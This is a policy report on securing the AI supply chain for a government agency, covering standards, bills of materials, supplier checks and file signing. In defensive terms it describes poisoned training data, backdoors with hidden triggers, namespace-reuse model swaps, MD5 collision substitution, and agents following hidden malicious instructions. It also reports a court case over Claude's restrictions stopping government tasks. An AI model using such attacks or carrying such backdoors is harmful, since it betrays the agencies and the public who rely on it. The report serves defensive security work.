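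The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is broader than any of these because it covers harms such as bias and loss of privacy as well as security. Its use is voluntary, and NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, as TechInformed notes. The framework recommends that organisations have policies on third-party software and data, and that they monitor the pretrained models they build on. The generative AI profile lists "value chain and component integration" among its 12 risks, which includes untraceable components and improperly vetted suppliers.

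Both documents focus more on what an organisation should worry about than on how to check it. Booth and colleagues link many of their tasks to parts of the framework, but not the task of verifying an acquired model or dataset.

### A common list of attacks

NIST also maintains a taxonomy that gives each type of attack on machine learning a name and a code. The taxonomy matters for the overlays because NIST builds them by matching attacks to controls, so an attack that no control addresses should show up as a gap.

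The latest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, SP 2400-102 (Hamin et al., 2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to reduce the damage. According to NIST's announcement, the new edition concentrates on AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence, and has a separate index for attacks on them. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and does not present it as a set of requirements.

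The January outline uses codes from the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to update the matches once the new edition is final. The taxonomy also covers only attacks, so it has no code for the problem if the agency's model does badly on handwritten letters because it learned from typed ones. An overlay built from the taxonomy alone could support a security score but would leave out much of what a reliability score has to measure.

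### The guidance from the NSA and allied agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) helps secure the national security systems that NIST's guidelines do not automatically cover. In May 2025, it and agencies abroad issued guidance on AI data security that described three main risks: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift, the gradual change that makes old training data a poor guide to new cases. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the guidance made ten recommendations.

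Broader guidance on the whole supply chain followed on 13 March 2026, according to the NSA's list of publications. It began as an Australian document. The summary of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the NSA and agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as partners in the update, which added sections on revising risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing whether a model performs as expected.

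The allied agencies divide the supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. In the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, most of the AI-specific advice concerns training data and models. The agencies advise organisations to keep checking software components as they would any others, and find that most risks to infrastructure and hardware resemble those in conventional systems. This agrees with the sorting of NIST's controls, which need hardly any reinterpretation for libraries.

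The advice on data and models is more concrete than NIST's. An organisation should keep an outside dataset on an isolated system, run automated tests on it, and move it to internal systems only once it meets a basic level of security. For models, it should keep a register of tested and approved versions, and test each new version before adding it. It should also require bills of materials for AI and software.

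Another suggestion is to train several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and compare them. A model trained on poisoned data may give noticeably different answers from the rest. The agency with the letters could train separate models on letters from different sources, but it would have to pay for several rounds of training. If the same false labels had spread to every source, the models would all give the same wrong answers, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. The allied agencies themselves doubt that the method is practical where the risk is low.

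They also acknowledge that the other measures can miss problems. A hash, for example, cannot show whether someone changed a dataset before it was published. They warn that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify and tell users to assess tools before relying on them. Like NIST, they do not give error rates for any of the tests they recommend, so an agency that followed all this advice would not know how much safer it had become.

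For most of the risks to data and models, their guidance gives the matching codes in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which can be used to look for gaps in the January outline. The guidance lists five codes under data poisoning, but only two appear beside the 11 controls that NIST has worked through. Those controls call for access limits, a baseline configuration, scanning and threat modelling, and none includes a method for finding poisoned records. The three missing codes include the one for planting backdoors through training data. Some of the 48 candidate controls, such as input validation, might fill part of the gap once NIST has worked them out.

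### How much is new

In 2022 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a note from its counterintelligence centre that focuses mainly on how to apply existing supply chain frameworks to machine learning. The centre argues that supply chain methods need adjusting for machine learning, but not because the frameworks are inadequate. Organisations have to understand that a model learns from examples, that data are a critical part of its supply chain, and that developers get much of their data, models and computing from others.

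To meet the note's standard for assessing a model, staff would need to know its provenance, how it was trained, which data were used and who had access to it. Someone who downloads a free model usually lacks this information. The framework may well be adequate in that it covers the right questions, but an agency that cannot answer them still has to decide whether to use the model.

Earlier models in the chain also matter because, according to ODNI, an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another, even one with a different design. An attacker who knew which public model the agency started from could practise on it in private, then send the agency a letter that its system would misread.

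Sherman (2025) tries to locate the boundary more exactly in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. He divides the data into seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software tool that connect models to other programs. He then compares the risks to each with existing standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and finds that many are ordinary data risks. For example, access limits, monitoring and encryption can protect model weights from theft in much the same way as they protect a customer database.

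Sherman finds at least two exceptions. Access limits and encryption will not stop people from poisoning training data that anyone can contribute to, so developers need ways to filter the data itself. They also need new protections against backdoors in neural networks, including tests of how the network behaves. Sherman warns against treating everything about AI as new, because policymakers might then ignore decades of work on data security.

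His remedy for both old and new risks is to "know your supplier", which means checking that everyone in the chain follows good security practices. This works best when the supplier is identifiable and has a reason to respond, so it would do little for a dataset that thousands of anonymous people helped label.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, puts more weight on how AI differs from ordinary software. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) argues that traditional security measures alone cannot deal with the risks. Ordinary software keeps sensitive information in particular places in memory, but a neural network spreads what it has learned over hundreds of millions of connections or more. An attacker can influence the network without breaking into anything, by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training data.

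Still, the coalition's proposals often extend familiar controls. One applies configuration management to the recipe for a training dataset, which might draw 80% of its text from highly trusted sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Because changing these shares can change the model, the coalition wants developers to record them in a way that reveals tampering.

The coalition and Sherman therefore disagree less than their opening claims suggest. The coalition says that traditional measures are not enough alone, and Sherman agrees in the cases of poisoning and backdoors. Neither proposes to discard the existing controls. They differ more in emphasis and in what they count as components. The allied agencies list six components, Sherman seven and the coalition four, so readers have to match up the categories before they can compare the advice. This difficulty supports the request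 for consistent terms that participants made at NIST's workshop.

### Adapting the controls or writing a separate standard

Federal agencies already have to select controls, document them and have them assessed. If NIST adapts those controls, agencies can use the same staff, plans and approvals for a system that contains a model. NIST designed the overlays to work alongside an organisation's existing security programme and controls. *SAFE-AI*, from the research organisation MITRE, takes a similar approach. It uses NIST's standards to choose and assess controls against AI-specific threats, and includes unclear model provenance among its supply chain concerns.

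Adapting the existing guidance also suits the way these systems work. The letter-sorting model runs on an ordinary server and uses ordinary libraries and files. An attacker who could not poison the dataset might steal a password and replace the model. A separate standard for AI could lead an agency to assign the model to one team and the server to another, with nobody responsible for the connection between them.

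Federal agencies' record is another argument against a second standard. GAO's 2020 audit found that they had carried out little of the existing guidance. An agency that has not yet listed its software suppliers is unlikely to do better with additional rules about datasets.

Adapting existing guidance, however, can make a difficult problem look solved. "Scan for vulnerabilities" is a reasonable requirement for a library, where a scanner can compare version numbers with a list of known flaws. If the same requirement is applied to a model, an assessor may mark it as met after a malware scan that could not have found a backdoor. A separate standard could define what counts as a test of a model and what evidence a tester must keep.

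NIST could also write guidance for publishers. Its controls are mainly for organisations that run systems, and a student who uploads a model to a hub has no reason to read them. A short standard on what to release with a model, such as a description of the training data and a signature, might reach more publishers. NIST's planned overlay for developers could meet part of this need, but it is one of the later volumes in a series that is already behind schedule.

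An agency also has to combine several documents with different structures, some of them drafts. A single standard would be easier to use when first published, but it would be no easier to keep current, and NIST would need the same experts to write it.

On balance, adapting the existing controls is better for most of the work, since few of them fail outright. The exceptions need new controls, one for examining training data before use and one for testing a model for planted behaviour. NIST could add both within the overlays, and it has asked for suggestions about missing controls. Deciding what an organisation must do to satisfy them would be harder. A requirement to test for backdoors is of little use unless NIST can name a test that finds them often enough without rejecting too many good models.

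## Listing the components and ranking them by importance

Before the agency with the letters can apply these controls, its staff need to identify the system's components and decide which ones to examine closely, because they cannot test all of them with equal care.

### Building the inventory

The libraries on the server are the easiest components to list, because tools can find them and the other libraries they depend on. Models take more work, since a program may fetch one by name when it starts. Staff can search the agency's code for such names, but a name in a file does not prove that the program uses the model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found the names of Hugging Face models in Python files from 194,674 GitHub projects. A search for commands that load a model confirmed its use in 167,959 of them, or about six in seven.

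Staff then trace each model back to its origins. They can use the rule given to annotators in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025): a model is derived from another if its makers took the other's weights and then trained them further, compressed them or merged them with those of another model. Sharing a design or some code is not enough. The base model may be named in the model card (the description a publisher posts with a model), in the model's other files or in a research paper. Staff repeat the search for each base model until they reach one trained from scratch or find a gap in the record.

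Datasets come last, and staff have to look for them in training records because the finished system does not contain them. Staff should record each dataset's full name, including the publisher. Model cards often omit the publisher, and Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of 12,514 dataset references to a dataset on the hub.

### The fields in a bill of materials

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, revised its standard for software bills of materials (SBOMs) on 29 July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, the author's digital signature, when it was written, and the tool used. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm, and relationship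 to other components.

If a field is empty, the author must state whether the information is unknown or withheld. This is particularly useful for models, because it distinguishes a publisher who never knew what was in the training data from one who knows but will not disclose it.

The standard fits machine learning poorly in other ways too. CISA applies it to AI software but adds no AI-specific fields, and lets authors leave out files that are not code. This seems to allow an agency to omit its datasets and perhaps even its model file. CISA also defines a dependency as a component that another needs in order to operate, so training data may not count, because a trained model can operate without it.

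*Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), from May 2026, fills most of these gaps. The working group, which includes CISA and agencies from the other G7 countries, added 13 elements for models and 10 for datasets, among others. It also counts a component as related to another if it is "largely derived" from it, which covers fine-tuning. CISA wants a single producer listed for each component, but the G7 group allows several for a model, since one company may have trained it and another fine-tuned it. Combining the two documents gives roughly the following fields.

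| Component | To identify it | To record its origins |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Name, version, producer, identifier, hash, licence | The other libraries it needs |
| Base model | The same, with a hash of the weights | Training methods, training datasets, any earlier model, known limitations |
| Fine-tuned version | The same, with a new hash | Exact version of the base model, fine-tuning data and settings |
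| Dataset | Name, identifier, hash, licence | Sources, collection, cleaning and labelling, any earlier dataset, sensitive contents |

These lists must follow a common format for computers to process them. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and tells organisations to accept either. Both began as formats for software, but CycloneDX can now treat a model as a component with its own provenance and licence, and SPDX is gaining profiles that describe datasets, models and the relationships between them. For most agencies, whether anyone has the information to fill in matters more than which format they choose.

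### An entry for the letter-sorting model

With invented details, and in plain words instead of either format, the agency's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Letter Router 1.3, 2 November 2026 |
| Producer | The agency's digital services team |
| Hash of the weights | SHA-256: 7c1e…b204 |
| Base model | Example-Text-Small 2.0, downloaded from a hub on 4 May 2026; separate entry with its own hash |
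| Base model's training data | Unknown: the card names none and the publisher has not replied |
| Fine-tuning data | Public Letters, version 4; separate entry; identity of the labellers unknown |
| Libraries | Transformers and PyTorch, with exact versions in separate entries |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 according to the base model's card; licence text missing |
| Known limitations | Few handwritten letters in the fine-tuning data |
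| Used by | Post room |

The entry is useful even with two unknowns. If someone discovers false labels in version 4 of the dataset, the agency can see at once that it has to retrain this model.

### How complete and accurate the records are

The agency's two unknowns are typical. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. An automatic tool produced a bill of materials for each model and scored its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7, including 20 points that every model earned for basic fields such as the format's name. Licences appeared in 73% of the bills, training datasets in 39% and technical limitations in 17%.

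The score measures whether a field is filled in, not whether its contents are useful or true. Almost every list had a description, but only 211 were more than a placeholder. Some of the gaps may come from the tool rather than the publishers. For example, it found no statement of intended use for any of the models, although model cards are meant to contain one.

Less popular models are less well documented. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, examined all 2,751,212 models on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no information about their model family. Some of these presumably had no base model to name because their makers trained them from scratch. Among the most downloaded fifth, the figure was 54.3%. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that 52.7% of about 317,000 language models had no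 statement of how their makers had derived them. Jewitt and colleagues tried to trace the training data of 152,246 models, made up of those with at least one "like" and the earlier models they came from. They could link only 39,942, or about 26%, to a dataset on Hugging Face, even counting datasets listed only for an earlier model in the chain.

Estimates of how many models have a card differ. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% do, with a median card length of 238 words, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% have none. The two may have used different samples or counted cards differently. Having a card is also a low standard, since a card can omit the training data and the base model.

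Wrong entries are harder to count than missing ones. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that the field for a base model is optional and nobody verifies it, and users often copy the information from another model's page. In September 2024 a publisher promoted Reflection-70B as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but other users compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) examined 31 cards for models of one specialised type. Of these, 20 described the training data, but only seven named public datasets. During model selection, the study also found one model that did not come from its stated base and a supposed fine-tune whose text weights were identical to those of its base. These problems turned up in a handful of models being studied for another purpose, so they may be fairly common, but the sample is too small to give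 a rate.

Licence labels also often lack supporting evidence. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, which lets people reuse the work on a few conditions. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of these models and from 96.5% of 1,015 datasets.

Software can fill some of the gaps. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program that searched the text of each card for model names found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. The method in *modelDNA* compares samples of the weights, which can expose false claims as well as fill in missing information. Language models can also write missing cards from a model's files and papers, but *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that only 54% of such cards were entirely correct. Most of the others had one faulty section, often with a wrong dataset size or training setting.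 An agency could use such a card as a draft, labeled as machine-written.

None of these methods can recover the contents of a training dataset that the publisher never described.

### Ranking the components by criticality

Once staff have listed the components, they can rank them. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (NIST IR 8179; Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) sets out NIST's method as five processes, labelled A to E.

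In process A, the organisation writes down the scope of the analysis, who will do it, and what should prompt a review, such as a new vulnerability or a change to the system.

Process B starts from the organisation's goals. Staff map the activities that serve a goal and divide them into workflow paths, each with a beginning and an end. The agency's goal might be to get every letter to the right office within two days. Routine letters could follow one path and appeals with a legal deadline another. Staff then consider each path in five operating states: stopped, impaired, normal, faster than normal, and running with unintended results. They give each path a baseline level of criticality based on the harm these states would cause. The appeals path gets the highest level, because a late letter could cause someone to lose the right to appeal.

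Process C repeats this for the systems on the critical path. For the sorting software, unintended results are worse than a breakdown. If the software stopped, clerks could sort by hand and most letters would arrive a day late. If it kept running but misplaced a few appeals, people might not notice until the deadlines had passed.

Process D does the same for the components inside each system. Paulsen and colleagues assume these components are pieces of technology and tell staff to find the ones that carry out each function. A training dataset carries out no function in the running system, so staff could easily leave it out of the analysis. They can avoid this by treating training as a separate workflow path.

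When a supplier reveals little about what is inside a product, Paulsen and colleagues suggest testing it extensively, getting assurances in a contract, or assuming that it is critical and adding safeguards. The publisher of a free model offers no contract. If staff assumed that every model with missing information was critical, most models on a hub would be ranked as critical, and the ranking would no longer help anyone choose. Ranking components mainly by what they could do inside the agency's own system is better, because staff can work that out without the publisher.

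In Process E, staff work back up from the components to the goals. They look for components that several systems share, dependence on a single supplier, and safeguards already in place, and then set the final levels. For example, they might find that the agency also uses the same base model to summarise complaints, and that clerks check a random sample of sorted letters.

| Component | Worst plausible result | Baseline | What the review finds | Final |
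|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A hidden trigger delays certain appeals | High | A second system uses it; random samples would rarely include the trigger | High |
| Library that opens attachments | An attacker runs commands on the server | High | No other safeguard | High |
| Dataset of labelled letters | Appeals on one subject go to the wrong office | High | Clerks would probably notice a frequent error | Moderate |
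| Library that draws monthly charts | A report is late | Low | It runs on the same server and can read every letter | High |

The last process is needed because of the charting library. The library's job is unimportant, but a malicious version could do as much damage as a malicious version of the library that opens attachments. Moving the charting library to a separate machine that holds only the monthly totals would return its ranking to low, and would probably cost less than examining its code. The agency should then focus most of its effort on the base model and the attachment library, followed by the dataset.

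The final levels reflect both the harm a component could do and how well existing safeguards limit it. If the clerks stopped checking samples, the dataset's level would return to high, so the agency should record the reason beside each level. Paulsen and colleagues also let each organisation choose its own scale, so one agency's "moderate" may be another's "high".

### How concentrated use is

Process E identifies components shared within one organisation. The list that Lohn proposed would identify those shared across all critical systems, and it would be more practical if those systems relied on relatively few components. Use of public models seems to be concentrated. In Erfan and colleagues' 2026 snapshot, only 97,940 of 2,942,466 models (about 3.3%) had more than 100 downloads. Jewitt and colleagues counted 1,922,385 models in August 2025, of which only 7.7% had at least one "like". The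 28,516 applications they could trace back to named datasets relied on just 6,664 models and 3,338 datasets.

Erfan and colleagues report that four libraries dominate the models on Hugging Face: transformers, safetensors, peft and diffusers. All four originated at Hugging Face, which Jewitt and colleagues describe as the dominant hub for open models and datasets. Hugging Face is therefore important both as a distributor and as a source of code. Lohn's main example of a widely used library in 2021 was TensorFlow, so a list from that time would need revising today.

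This evidence supports listing a few thousand components rather than trying to examine millions, but it is weaker as a guide to which components to list. The figures count models and do not give the share of all downloads that goes to the most popular ones. They also come from public hubs and public code, while the systems Lohn had in mind belong to defence and intelligence agencies. A rarely downloaded model could be essential to one of those systems, and only the agencies' own inventories would reveal it.

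### Whether inventories stay current

One objection is that a list is out of date almost as soon as it is finished. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every version of a product, but concedes that this could overwhelm both producers and customers of cloud services, which may change many times a day. It suggests that these customers fetch a snapshot automatically when they need one. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* explains that a January 2026 OMB memorandum allows agencies, but does not require them, to write contracts that oblige producers to supply a current SBOM on request.

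The problem is smaller for the letter-sorting system, because the agency runs its own copies. A stored model file does not change by itself, and staff can generate a new entry whenever they replace it. Knowledge about the file can still go out of date, for instance when someone finds a flaw in a library or false labels in a dataset. An inventory is more valuable then, because without one the agency would have to search every system for the affected component.

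An incomplete list is a more serious problem than an outdated one. CISA's standard does not include tests of completeness, but CISA suggests that organisations use tools that analyse finished software to detect unlisted components. These tools can find an unlisted library but not an unlisted dataset, because a dataset leaves no file in the finished software.

### Whether developers will disclose their training data

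The G7 elements are voluntary, so companies may decline to describe their training data if they regard it as a trade secret or fear copyright lawsuits. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the elements with parallel duties in the European Union's AI Act, which are binding once in effect. A developer who has to document a model for European regulators would have less work to do for an American buyer.

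A company can also describe its data without publishing it. The G7 group asks for details such as the sources, collection method and labelling steps, which a company could give to a customer in confidence. If it refuses, CISA's rule at least makes the refusal visible, and a buyer may treat a list that withholds essential information as incomplete.

These replies work fairly well with commercial suppliers, who want the sale. They do little to persuade someone who gives a model away, but the agency can still choose a different model. The models that Erfan and colleagues examined included 1,266 for classifying text, which is the agency's task, and 720 of those named at least one dataset. Choosing from these 720 would leave the agency with fewer options, and perhaps less accuracy, but its staff may be able to inspect the training data.

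## Establishing who made a component and whether the file is authentic

If the agency picks one of those 720 models, its staff still need to check who published it and whether the file on their server is the one that publisher released. These checks are separate because a file can be authentic even if nobody can identify the person who released it. Knowing the publisher doesn't guarantee a good model either, since a well-known company can release a bad one.

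### Researching the supplier

NIST published SP 1326, a short guide to due diligence, on 8 July 2026. Due diligence is the research a buyer does on a supplier or product before making a decision. Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026), in *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management*, divide this research into five parts: foreign ownership, control or influence; provenance; resilience; basic security practices; and supply chain tiers, meaning the supplier's own suppliers. NIST (2026) presents this as the minimum reasonable research on a potential supplier.

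A NIST draft (2024) describes how to research a supplier. Staff first check government exclusion lists, since a match may make further research unnecessary. They then collect basic facts, such as the company's legal name, headquarters and place of incorporation. Basic due diligence uses only public information, while enhanced due diligence adds commercial databases and tools that map a company's suppliers. Researching each further tier of suppliers gives the buyer more information but costs much more. Under the draft, each organisation decides which findings are cause for concern.

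Some of the questions staff should ask are about the product: whether a component depends on a single maintainer, how often it is updated, and how many of its parts are unknown. Event-Stream depended on one tired volunteer, so it would have done badly on the first question.

### Risk factors and severity levels

Appendix E of SP 800-161 is for fuller assessments under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It lists 18 baseline risk factors. Six concern the agency's use of the product, including its purpose, its criticality, the data it can access and how heavily the agency relies on it. The other 12 concern the product, its maker and the supply chain behind them, including the maker's finances, staff, legal record and foreign ties. Agencies should consider all 18 factors for critical suppliers and products, and have more freedom when assessing other suppliers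 and products.

Staff attach a level of confidence to each finding. Boyens and colleagues warn that a risk indicator alone does not show that the risk is unacceptable or how severe it is. Staff then match the overall result to one of five levels.

| Level | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| 5 | An adversary threatens national security now or imminently |
| 4 | An adversary could harm national security |
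| 3 | An adversary could harm several agencies |
| 2 | High risk to something critical at one agency, with no adversary involved |
| 1 | Everything else |

Agencies must report risks at Level 3 and above to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which several agencies were waiting for in 2020.

The five-level scale works poorly when the publisher's intentions are unknown. An assessment record can describe a threat as "indeterminate", but the scale has no matching level. Read literally, it could put a serious risk from an unidentifiable publisher at Level 1, along with trivial risks. Agencies may keep their own rating methods and use the five levels only for comparison, so an agency could record the uncertainty separately.

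### When the publisher is only an account name

The table shows how much of the SP 1326 research the staff could still do if the publisher were a pseudonymous account with no contract, company or address.

| Part of the research | Company with a contract | Pseudonymous account |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ownership, control or influence | Owners, directors, headquarters, local laws | Nothing reliable; anyone can type a country into a profile |
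| Provenance | Development sites, bill of materials | Model card, file history, stated base model |
| Resilience | Finances, lawsuits, changes of leadership | Age of the account, past releases, replies to problem reports |
| Basic security practices | Past breaches, exposed systems, development methods | Little about the person, though staff can examine the component |
| Supply chain tiers | Subcontractors | Base models and datasets, if the card names them |

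Staff can also still assess the six factors in Appendix E about the agency's own use, because they don't need the publisher's help to do so. They can establish that the model will read confidential letters, that appeals depend on it, and that other models could replace it. These answers are enough to decide how much caution the model needs, but not whether the publisher is honest.

A long record of good work is only modest evidence of honesty. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years before adding a backdoor, which an engineer discovered in 2024. But many honest volunteers also use pseudonyms. The agency might reasonably accept a pseudonymous publisher for a low-criticality component and look for an identifiable one for the model that sorts appeals.

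### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

Even a reputable publisher can lose control of an account. In 2023 Lasso Security found more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face access tokens left in public code. A token works like a password for programs, and hundreds of these allowed the holder to change files, so someone could have replaced a model under its real publisher's name.

An attacker may be able to replace a model without stealing anything. Programs usually request a model by the publisher's name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account and the hub releases the name, somebody else can register it and upload a different model at the same address. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). It registered abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that gave it access to the machines running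 them on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

The agency can limit both attacks by downloading an exact version once, recording its hash, and running its own stored copy. Software that fetches the latest version each time it starts will download whatever the name's current owner has uploaded. A stored copy does not help if the takeover came before the download, so staff should check whether the account has recently changed owners or been inactive for a long time.

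### Country of origin and NIST's evaluations

A foreign government may be able to force a company to cooperate without its customers ever finding out. Boyens and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign if a supplier is based where the law requires cooperation with the security services and no independent court can review the services' demands. Their general caution about indicators also applies here.

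In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The report also warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. The comparison holds for dependence, since a model can also become hard to replace. It is weaker for remote control, because a stored model file cannot connect to its maker unless the surrounding software allows it, although a backdoor would work without that connection.

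NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models because the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the first evaluation, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better in nearly every category. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their input, which would matter to an agency that uses software to read letters from the public.

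Later results are more mixed. NIST found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and heavily censored in Chinese. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models, but NIST thought it might resist hijacking and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) better than other Chinese open-weight models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking tasks.

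These findings are about capability, safeguards and censorship, and none is evidence that someone planted a backdoor. They also differ between models from the same country, so testing the exact version is a better way to judge its safeguards than looking at where it was made. The maker's motives and legal obligations matter more for hidden behaviour, which tests may miss. The agency could reasonably set stricter requirements for a model from a country its government considers an adversary, particularly on the appeals path. It should apply the same requirements to an American fine-tune of that model, which has inherited most of its training.

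### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used supply chain law against Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

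Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the department relied on two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and FASCSA, the relevant part of which is section 4713 of title 41. Appendix E tells agencies to keep records that could support a decision under section 4713. The head of an agency must determine in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy on, block or disrupt its use.

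Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under section 3252 as unlawful retaliation against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

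On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. It held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department could not keep using an old one forever.

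Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", suggested that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, also criticises the ruling for widening the term and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

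On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the FASCSA exclusion remains in effect for now. Morse predicted that day that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

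The dispute was about restrictions Anthropic had disclosed and changes it might make later, not about any discovered tampering. On the majority's reading, a legal finding of "supply chain risk" can therefore mean that a buyer doubts a product will do what the buyer wants. An agency must obey an exclusion that applies to it, but should record the exclusion separately from evidence about the model's security.

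### Checking the file with a hash

Once staff have identified the publisher, they can check the file by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the publisher lists. This check is worth little if the file and the listed hash come from the same page, since an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. It is better to get the hash through another channel, or from a trusted list like the one Lohn suggested.

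The hash method also matters. MD5, an older method that some download pages still use, produces a 128-bit hash. Finding two files with the same MD5 hash by trial and error should take about 2^64 attempts, but researchers published a shortcut in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now produce such a pair in seconds. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

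An attacker still has no practical way to make a different file with the same MD5 hash as somebody else's finished file. But a publisher who prepares two files in advance can give them the same hash. The publisher could submit a harmless model for review, wait for it to appear on a list of approved components, and then distribute a harmful one in its place. Model files make this easier, because small changes to a few of their millions of numbers would hardly affect how the harmless version behaves.

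Shortened hashes have a similar weakness. PyTorch's download function can check as few as the first eight characters of a SHA-256 hash, which allow only about 4.3 billion combinations. So short a check catches damaged downloads, but a determined attacker could find a different file that passes it.

### Signing a model

A hash shows that two files are the same, and a digital signature links a file to whoever signed it. The signer has a private key, which is secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A model often consists of many files, so the tool treats them as a set:

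1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash for each file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key and releases the signature with the model.
3. The user's computer calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list.
4. The user's computer checks the signature with the public key, and the user confirms that the key belongs to the expected publisher.

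The last step is the weak point, because an attacker can sign a model with his own key. Publishers can use Sigstore, a free service, to avoid keeping long-term keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as email, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. It also records the signature in a public log, where the account's real owner can look for signatures by impostors. The user still has to know which account should have signed the model.

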